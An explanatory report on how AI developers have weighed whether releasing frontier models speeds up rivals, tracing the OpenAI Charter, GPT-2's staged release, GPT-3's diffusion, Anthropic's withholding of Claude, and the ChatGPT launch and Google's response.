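# How AI developers have assessed whether releasing a frontier model speeds up their rivals

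## What acceleration risk is and how a release can speed up rivals

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developer must decide when to release it, to whom, and how much to explain about it. Most of that decision concerns the people who will use the model and the harm some of them might do. But a release also affects other AI companies. Their researchers and customers see what the new model can do, and their managers may respond by training a larger model sooner or by dropping a month of testing. So even a developer that trusts its own model must consider before launch how other companies will respond.

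When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a concern about racing dynamics in the *GPT-4 System Card*. In such a race, each developer takes less time or care because it expects the others to do the same. OpenAI feared that this could lower safety standards, spread bad norms, and lead to "accelerated AI timelines". It called the danger "acceleration risk" and recruited forecasters to study how releasing GPT-4 might affect it.

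Competition can lower safety standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a company that spends less on safety to move faster. This improves its expected position in the race and worsens its competitors' positions, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. If they all do, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every system is riskier. A release can start this process. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies that see a competitor announce a breakthrough feel pressure to respond with their own releases, and often cut short planned safety evaluations.

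Norms are the practices developers come to treat as ordinary, such as publishing test results or giving outside evaluators time to work before a launch. If a leading company skips such a step and suffers nothing for it, that sets a precedent for others.

AI timelines are the dates by which people expect AI to reach some level of capability. Bringing those dates forward does harm only if the world would have used the extra time well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds this condition into an economic model of competing AI labs. In the model, safety researchers accumulate knowledge each month, and that knowledge lowers the danger at every later level of capability. Reaching powerful AI a month sooner therefore leaves one less month for safety research. Without that learning, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to systems already in use.

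A release can cause one of these harms without the others. For example, a rival might skip the last round of tests to launch a finished model three weeks early, which lowers its safety standards but barely speeds up capabilities. Another rival might double its chip order without changing its testing, which shortens timelines while keeping standards the same. A company can also set a bad example with a mediocre model that rivals don't need to catch up with. Measuring only how long rivals take to catch up would miss much of this harm.

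### The channels

The cheapest thing a release gives away is the knowledge that something works. This demonstration effect operates even when the method stays secret. Take a research project that would cost $50 million and earn $200 million if the approach succeeds. A manager who gives it a 20% chance expects $40 million back and turns it down. Once a competitor shows a working system, the manager's estimate might rise to 90% and the expected return to $180 million. (The competitor's head start may also shrink the $200 million, so a release can in principle discourage rivals as well as spur them.)

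For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the researcher Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor that sped up the others, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they seemed to lack the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with scale. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) guesses that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the two labs' work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. The estimate is very uncertain, and Cottier could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from that of insider knowledge or later excitement. A release that confirms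 what every lab already expects would probably change fewer plans than one that reveals a new kind of skill.

A rival that learns nothing from a release may still have to respond to it, because its customers can leave. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares rankings on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 rating points of the leader account for 70% of the usage. Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so this figure may overstate how quickly a large company would drop its supplier, but developers still have a good reason to keep their models close to the leader.

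Developers do seem to try to catch up with one another. The same study finds that their improvements concentrate in the capabilities where they lag competitors, and that the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. If the leader's releases had discouraged rivals, the gap would have widened. But it would also shrink if all these companies bought similar chips and read the same papers, so the smaller gap does not show that any particular release helped rivals catch up.

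A release can also attract investment to rivals. Rethink Priorities lists the investment that demonstrations attract among the ways in which deploying a model speeds up development. That money need not go to the company that gave the demonstration, because an investor who concludes from its success that the market is real may prefer to back a second company at a lower price. Investors also see less than engineers do. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that investors see benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, and that a follower can come close to the leader's scores without matching the leader's ability to recover from errors. Investors may then back a follower that is further behind than it looks.

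Published methods help rivals more directly. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) treats technical progress as a mixture of small refinements and rarer large leaps. People need to see the best current solution to keep refining it, and otherwise depend more on leaps. Disclosure can therefore speed up the frontier by letting more people refine that solution. Rivals can also use more than the paper that announces a model. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and details of how to spread training across many chips gradually supply what others need to reproduce a model that its developer keeps closed. Even Meta and AI21 Labs, which had plenty of engineers, built on Megatron-LM, training code that the chip company Nvidia had made public.

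Gan's model includes an exception in which publishing slows the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would bring no reward and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan notes that real releases differ from this case because they come with a lag and labs keep some research private. If only one developer publishes, its rivals can imitate its work faster, but the race does not slow down.

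Even if a developer publishes none of its methods, a rival with access to its model can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during a campaign by one of these labs, MiniMax, the lab redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

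Observers disagree about how much of followers' progress comes from copying. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, which suggests that it helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier. However, a leader may speed up in response as followers get closer.

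### The choices a developer controls

Four decisions about a release can affect these channels. The developer decides when to release the model (timing) and how prominently to announce it and show what it can do (publicity). It also decides who can use the model and how (form of access). It can let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or it can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send requests through an online interface, called an API. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available in steps, by model size or by group of users, with time between the steps. The fourth decision is what to publish about how the model was built (technical disclosure).

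| Channel | Choices that matter most | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a capability is reachable | Publicity, timing | A quiet launch changes fewer rivals' plans; a delay postpones the proof |
| Customer demand | Form of access, timing | With a small group of users, fewer customers can compare and switch |
| New investment | Publicity, form of access | Striking demonstrations and visible sales draw in capital |
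| Published methods | Technical disclosure | Rivals must rediscover whatever the developer withholds, including data and tools |
| Copying from outputs | Form of access | Identity checks and usage limits reduce the supply of outputs; open weights remove those controls |

A developer's choices about access and publicity interfere with one another. Cottier found that excitement about GPT-3 surged when people began posting what they had done with the API, not when OpenAI published the paper. When a developer opens access widely, users create much of the publicity, even if the developer's own announcement is modest.

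Delaying a release postpones every channel through which it could help rivals, but the company can keep improving its models in private while it waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to develop. When each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes the slowdown harder to sustain. Holding back a release may slow the rivals who would have learned from it but also make them more suspicious of the company's undisclosed work.

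### Two meanings of "acceleration"

People also use "acceleration" to mean AI research speeding up because AI models do some of it. Gan's model includes this effect. It covers development from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it assumes that research at the end goes ten times as fast as at the start with the same computing power. At full speed, this development takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about three on the second.

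A lab could speed up its own research by using its model internally, without releasing it or telling anyone. A chatbot that is poor at research could still prompt competitors to race. Developers assess research ability by giving the model research tasks and measuring the results, but assessing the effect on rivals requires predicting what managers, customers and investors will do. The two effects overlap when a developer sells a model that is good at AI research, because competitors' engineers may want to use it. However, AsiaOne reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. OpenAI conflated the two meanings of acceleration in 2023. In a passage on economic effects, it referred readers to the card's acceleration section, which is about racing, for the idea that AI may speed up the development of better AI.

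Most of what developers publish about either kind of acceleration appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a report released with a model that describes its risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The GPT-4 card, for example, covers faults such as convincing but false text and the steps OpenAI took before launch. A safety framework is a standing policy that applies across models and sets levels of dangerous capability, with the safeguards each level requires. A system card can then report how the developer has classified a given model under its framework. The *GPT-5 System Card*, for example, treats gpt-5-thinking as "High capability" in biology and chemistry under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When a framework sets a level for AI research, that level covers what the model can do, not how competitors respond.

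### Private and public interest

A developer has commercial reasons to want its rivals to move slowly. Keeping its methods secret and blocking mass copying protect its sales, and if quick imitation intensifies a race between developers, these measures also benefit the public by reducing acceleration risk.

A developer's commercial interest in slowing its rivals overlaps less with the public interest than it appears to. Fudenberg and Koh write a firm's profit as e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α and β are positive numbers with α the larger, so profit rises with the firm's own capability and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on whichever firm is further ahead. Slowing the follower therefore raises the leader's profit but doesn't reduce the risk unless the leader also slows down. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026),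 a competitor that distils the leader's model can undercut it on price, but users may gain from better models on the market. A developer that cites acceleration risk when it blocks distillation may be right about the risk, but it is also protecting its profits.

A developer's interests differ most clearly from everyone else's over how fast it should move. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to reach a market can win customers who find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. They add that latecomers also have advantages, since they can build on the leader's research and wait to see what customers want, and that a race to the bottom is less likely where being first is worth little. Where being first is valuable, a company that delays bears the loss itself, while much of the added safety benefits everyone else.

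Gan tries to quantify this. In the model, each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its research adds but keeps all of the commercial gain from arriving earlier. A rule holding all three to the same share of computing power for research would lengthen the passage from 18 months to 69. These figures describe a scenario, since Gan takes the 18 months from another group's worked example and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose that speed. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the lab loses ground to them while gaining only a fraction of the safety that a common rule would bring.

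## 2018 to 2020: the OpenAI Charter, GPT-2 and GPT-3

### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, published its Charter, a short statement of the principles by which it meant to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

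In response to this worry, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, and described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The promise applies only near the end of a race that OpenAI is losing, and it does not cover how OpenAI's own releases might affect other labs' pace. OpenAI would also have to judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. In tension with this promise, the Charter also held that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", although rivals can learn the most from the releases of a lab in that position.

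OpenAI also expected that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research over time, while sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI later quoted the passage about a race in the GPT-4 system card, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentioned the promise among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

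### The staged release of GPT-2

Within a year, OpenAI acted on its expectation that it would publish less. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

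OpenAI said it held back GPT-2's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It discussed other labs only because they might supply the same model to the same abusers. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their copy, but thought that holding back the weights would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It mentioned the pace of AI research once, as a drawback of control, saying that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic that restricting such research would slow down AI as a whole.

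In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2 and began sharing the larger models privately with selected researchers in AI and security. The full sequence of releases took nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI reported about other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many could already train a model about this capable |
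| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Others had released larger models since August |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

By May, other groups' progress had become one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing a larger version of GPT-2. In making its decision, OpenAI considered how likely others were to replicate the model and when, how easily people could use each size of model, what they were using it for, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. Considering replication is a way to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. The added risk is small if abusers can soon get an equivalent model elsewhere.

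OpenAI considered how far others had progressed in order to judge how much harm its own release might add. It did not consider how much the release would speed up their progress, which an assessment of acceleration risk would have required. Its approach could also contribute to a race, because if several labs treat their rivals' progress as a reason to release, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

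In August, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, although several organisations had built the systems to train one. Hugging Face, which develops language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had both adopted a staged approach. The startup AI21 Labs had released its own text generator only at a size that was already public. OpenAI found the conversations behind this coordination hard to arrange, because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

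Although these groups held back releases, training continued in the field. By August Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Nvidia first wrote its Megatron-LM code for this model. So withholding the weights, data and training code did not stop a well-equipped company from taking up the idea within six months.

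OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the model's staged release in November. Larger models were already public by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of the full process.

The delay gave researchers time to study the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though this could mean that the delay had helped or that the danger had been small from the start.

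In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text written by GPT-2 models of different sizes. On a ten-point scale, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. But OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model in August, so it was comparing the new risk with one it had recently added. The full model's gain in credibility over the 355-million-parameter model was more than four times as large.

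### Criticisms of the decision

Many AI researchers disliked the decision because it broke a norm of their field. Shevlane describes this norm in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Researchers expect one another to publish models as well as papers, which lets others check that a model performs as described and build on it. Researchers and the institutions that reward open publication resisted attempts to restrict sharing.

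OpenAI responded by sharing the larger models with partners, including four research organisations that studied misuse, bias and detection. This allowed some outside checking, but OpenAI chose who got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to help decide such questions, partly because auditors may seem to risk losing early access if they share unflattering results.

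Others doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify an exception. The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release but did not claim to settle the question. Some people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had long made it possible to fake images. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

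Replication by others was a harder problem for OpenAI. A government that wants to run a large propaganda campaign can pay to train its own model, so withholding the weights mainly stops people with less money or skill. Even they may not have to wait long, since graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 using computing power from a Google research scheme. OpenAI acknowledged in November that motivated actors could build such models without any release, and it had never promised to prevent this. From the beginning, it had called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It wanted AI researchers to start working out when to hold back results, as researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long done.

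Staged release survived as an idea, although *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives an example of how easily it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Safety as a collective action problem

In July 2019, between the second and third GPT-2 releases, Askell and two co-authors, all affiliated with OpenAI, published their analysis of competition and safety. They describe the race to cut safety spending as a collective action problem, in which each company's own best choice leaves all of them worse off. They use a simple game to show what could prevent this outcome.

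Suppose two companies each decide whether to develop responsibly ("cooperate") or not ("defect"). A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. If it believes that the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

For example, let *a* be 10, *b* 0, *c* 8 and *d* 4. If *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates, cooperating is worth 10*p* and defecting 4*p* + 4, so the company should cooperate only if it thinks *p* is above two-thirds. If *b* rises to 2, because a company that holds back alone loses fewer customers, *p* need only be above one-half. But if *c* rises to 11, because launching first has become more valuable, defecting is worth more whatever the value of *p*.

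Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation from this inequality:

- each company has more confidence that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*)
- both gain more when both cooperate (a higher *a*)
- a company loses less if it cooperates alone (a higher *b*)
- a company gains less from exploiting the other's restraint (a lower *c*)
- both suffer more when both defect (a lower *d*)

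When the leading companies are closely matched, cooperation becomes harder, because a company that cuts corners has a better chance of overtaking the others. The paper cites the Charter's promise as a step a company can take against such a race. In the game's terms, a lab that believes the promise can slow down for safety testing with less fear of losing to OpenAI, but only if it expects OpenAI to judge it careful and close to success.

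Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about one another, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight, and support rewards or penalties that favour high standards. A company can be more open by explaining its release decisions. The paper describes the GPT-2 release as an experiment in responsible publication that might make it less risky for labs to collaborate on research. A lab can build trust by explaining its safety testing, but it may help its rivals move faster if it also explains its training methods. Askell and colleagues accept that developers should keep some information private.

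They also ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety even though they too profit from reaching the market sooner. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, legal liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Voluntary cooperation may need similar support. They note that the US nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

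In the model, companies simply cooperate or defect, but real companies can take more or less care, cut safety without realising it, or disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. According to the paper, a single game also makes cooperation look harder than it is, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating, but very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single game. That would make cooperation harder in the late stage of AGI development, the part of the race that worried OpenAI most in the Charter.

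The labs that copied OpenAI's staged release in 2019 showed that some cooperation was possible, but they probably gave up little by doing so because language models were not yet a large business.

### GPT-3 and the labs that followed

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model's design and training in detail but withheld the weights and sold access through an API.

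OpenAI published no assessment of how GPT-3 would affect other labs, but some of its staff had considered the question privately. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* quotes interviews in which OpenAI employees told Shevlane that they had delayed the GPT-3 paper. One called the delay something they could do about the risks of AGI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". A senior member of OpenAI described the strain of waiting while another lab might publish first. OpenAI's researchers also tried to avoid hype when writing the paper and discussed the model's weaknesses. OpenAI was therefore already using timing and publicity to limit its influence on the field three years before it introduced the term "acceleration risk".

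By withholding the weights, OpenAI kept people from using the model without its permission. But the paper showed other labs that a much larger model, trained with much more computing power, could gain impressive new abilities. Some researchers thought OpenAI should have protected this finding rather than the weights. They feared that publishing it would speed up progress toward advanced AI and leave the world less time to prepare.

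Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed attempt to find out whether GPT-3's release sped up rivals. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. For each model, Cottier estimated when its developers finished it, what it cost, and how much they published about it. The study distinguishes between deliberate replication of GPT-3, research that modified its methods, and independent discovery.

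How long rivals took to catch up with GPT-3 depends on whether catching up means training a comparable model, announcing one or replicating GPT-3 itself. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders would have underestimated how quickly it had caught up. The first comparable model to be announced was HyperClova, from the South Korean company Naver, about a year after the GPT-3 paper. Meta completed the first successful replication, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper and offered the weights to approved researchers.

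Publicity, the factor that Cottier ranks first, seems to have mattered most to the labs that already had the means to build such a model, while published details mattered more to everyone else. Cottier estimates that disclosing the settings used to train a GPT-3-like model saves about 8% of the computing power needed to replicate it, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. The lack of public training code probably delayed EleutherAI, an independent research group, by two months, but Meta by only two weeks. Computing power was the main obstacle, and it was getting cheaper. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 but $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, partly because Meta had better chips.

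Other labs might have built such models anyway. In January 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow, which gave others a reason to build larger ones. DeepMind had also begun to scale up its language models, though Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another lab would have taken about six months longer to reach a similar result, the same figure used for GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind.

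To check how surprising GPT-3 was, Cottier also estimated when people in the field would have expected a model trained with that much computing power. The result was 11 months after GPT-3 appeared, a weighted average of three very different estimates. The general trend in computing power gave 25 months, an adjustment for the largest projects gave two, and a researcher's informal remark suggested 12. Cottier gave the two-month estimate the most weight. The average therefore supports the claim that GPT-3 came early, but it is weak evidence of how early.

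Cottier acknowledges that the study generalises from a few cases in one field and that many of its conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. The study also looks mainly at capabilities, not at whether rivals tested their models less carefully.

In the study, Cottier gives more weight to delay than the OpenAI employee did. Cottier thinks GPT-3 finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI could have published the paper about four months earlier. DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for an estimated nine months. Cottier believes both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but does not calculate by how much. Cottier also says OpenAI might have been able to wait longer without another lab publishing first, and urges developers to check whether they are in a race to publish before acting as if they are.

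## 2022 to 2024: Anthropic holds back Claude, OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Anthropic's restraint ends

Some of the people who trained GPT-3 soon had to decide again how much of their work to reveal to other developers. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic. By the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, Claude, which it kept private. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

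### Three explanations for keeping Claude private

Anthropic's written explanation is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement published that March, the month Claude launched. Anthropic said it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It mentioned this decision while discussing its capabilities work, which it generally did not publish because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Anthropic said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

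The remark about the gap implies that rivals and their customers learn more from a release when the model is further ahead of anything they have seen, so a developer can limit acceleration by waiting until others have caught up. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy also ties delay to a significant lead. But Anthropic did not say how it measured the gap or what it thought an earlier release would have done.

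Anthropic believed that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods worked only on large models. Falling far behind the frontier would therefore slow the research it considered most urgent. Anthropic also did not want its safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Building Claude but using it only privately seemed to serve both aims.

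Amodei discussed the decision to hold back Claude with TIME magazine in May 2024. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that he worried about the consequences of a release and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose to continue internal safety testing. Amodei suspected he had been right but called the matter "not totally clear-cut".

By February 2026, Amodei was explaining the decision to hold back Claude solely by the risk of a race. According to NDTV, he said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast that month that Anthropic had feared releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

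| Date | Kind of statement | Part played by safety work | Part played by fear of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Written by the company | Anthropic wanted Claude for safety research | Implied by the care over demonstrations and the wait for a smaller gap |
| May 2024 | A journalist's account of an interview | Anthropic continued to test Claude internally | Stated alongside the testing |
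| February 2026 | Amodei's spoken recollection | A race would leave less time to build safely | The main reason |

Each reason implies a different date for ending the delay. If Anthropic was testing whether Claude was safe to release, it could have launched once Claude passed, whatever other companies were doing. If it feared starting a race, it had to wait for another company to release a model first. Anthropic launched Claude after ChatGPT appeared and explained the timing by the state of public models, which fits the second reason better. Safety research, the purpose Anthropic gave in 2023, did not require a delay. A company can study a model while selling it, although a team of 50 might struggle to do both.

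The later accounts also benefit from hindsight, since by 2024 and 2026 it was clear that a chatbot could set off a race. This was much less obvious in the summer of 2022. One recollection does suggest that Amodei had the race in mind before ChatGPT. The writer Gwern described a long conversation the two had in late October 2022 about how Anthropic could avoid contributing to one. But Gwern made this public only after the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, so it isn't a record from the time either.

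### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, an executive told employees that they would instead launch a free public chatbot, built on an older model, in two weeks. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported this change of plan in a column reprinted in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). People with knowledge of the company told Roose that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and that they thought an early launch would provide feedback for improving GPT-4.

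Other reporting confirms the two-week schedule but gives several motives. Two of the chatbot's developers, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, recall in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. They say John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, cast the deciding vote. He and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised tools. It reversed course when those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom.

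The most specific claim about competition came in June 2026, in a Reuters report that Daily Sabah published as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022 and that Altman immediately ordered staff to speed up a competing product. One of them recalled, "We got to ship this in two weeks."

Two news organisations, reporting more than three years apart, heard from insiders that fear of rivals hastened the launch. Their sources are anonymous and may overlap, and neither report cites a document from the time. The employees who spoke under their own names gave more flattering reasons, as employees usually would. Competition was probably one of the reasons. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have launched that month without it, since Schulman and Altman favoured an early release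 anyway and the company already had most of the system.

If the reports are right, OpenAI was reacting to competitors' products before any had launched. The effect on safety is less clear. Kim told The Verge that nobody had tested the chatbot for security vulnerabilities when the two-week sprint began, and that the team spent much of the sprint trying to break it. But Schulman said OpenAI had been testing earlier versions with outside users for months (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*).

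### Whether a quiet launch limits acceleration

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and Twitter posts by Altman. Inside the company it was a "low-key research preview". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2023). Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, later testified that the board learned of the launch through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

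Hardly anyone at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic describes a betting pool on how many users it would have in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days and had more than 30 million after two months.

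Their low guesses were reasonable given the evidence they had. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no attention. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. But OpenAI had also given a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the team, and about 10% of them used it every day. The team first read this as weak interest and only later as evidence that some people would keep coming back.

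ChatGPT's model was not much of an advance. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available through the company's API for almost a year. Schulman said standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but people found it easier to use. Rival labs therefore learned how many people wanted a language model, but little about what such models could do. A developer that judged acceleration risk only by comparing its model's abilities with those of existing models would have expected ChatGPT's release to have almost no effect on rivals.

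OpenAI made a roughly similar comparison for a different purpose. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, said the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5, the family of models behind it, was already in public use. Schulman thought it was ready if it was more factual and safer than models people could already use. Both were reasoning about the marginal risk of harm to or by users. None of the four OpenAI staff Heaven interviewed mentions considering how other companies would respond.

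Google responded within weeks. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's agenda over nine days and decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, then had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to put aside their usual caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (January 2023) reported that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms.

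Google already had the technology. Reporters for the Times interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and concluded that large companies had held back because they feared rogue chatbots and economic and legal trouble, according to a passage of the article quoted on the blog New Savanna (2023). Those fears had less influence once ChatGPT was out. ChatGPT thus seems to have changed how much risk these companies would accept more than what they knew how to build. This change in accepted risk is the part of acceleration risk that concerns safety standards. The reports show pressure for faster review, but they don't identify particular tests that Google skipped.

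After the launch, Altman tried to dampen the excitement. He called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" on Twitter, and when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the post. People familiar with his views told Roose that he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for later models, but they did not mention a race. His efforts came too late to have much effect, because millions of people were already trying the chatbot and sharing its answers.

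As with GPT-3, users created much of the publicity, so limiting access would probably have slowed the reaction more than limiting the announcement did. A louder launch might still have provoked rivals even faster, and OpenAI again discussed the value of quiet communications in the GPT-4 system card four months later.

### Whether Anthropic's restraint bought time

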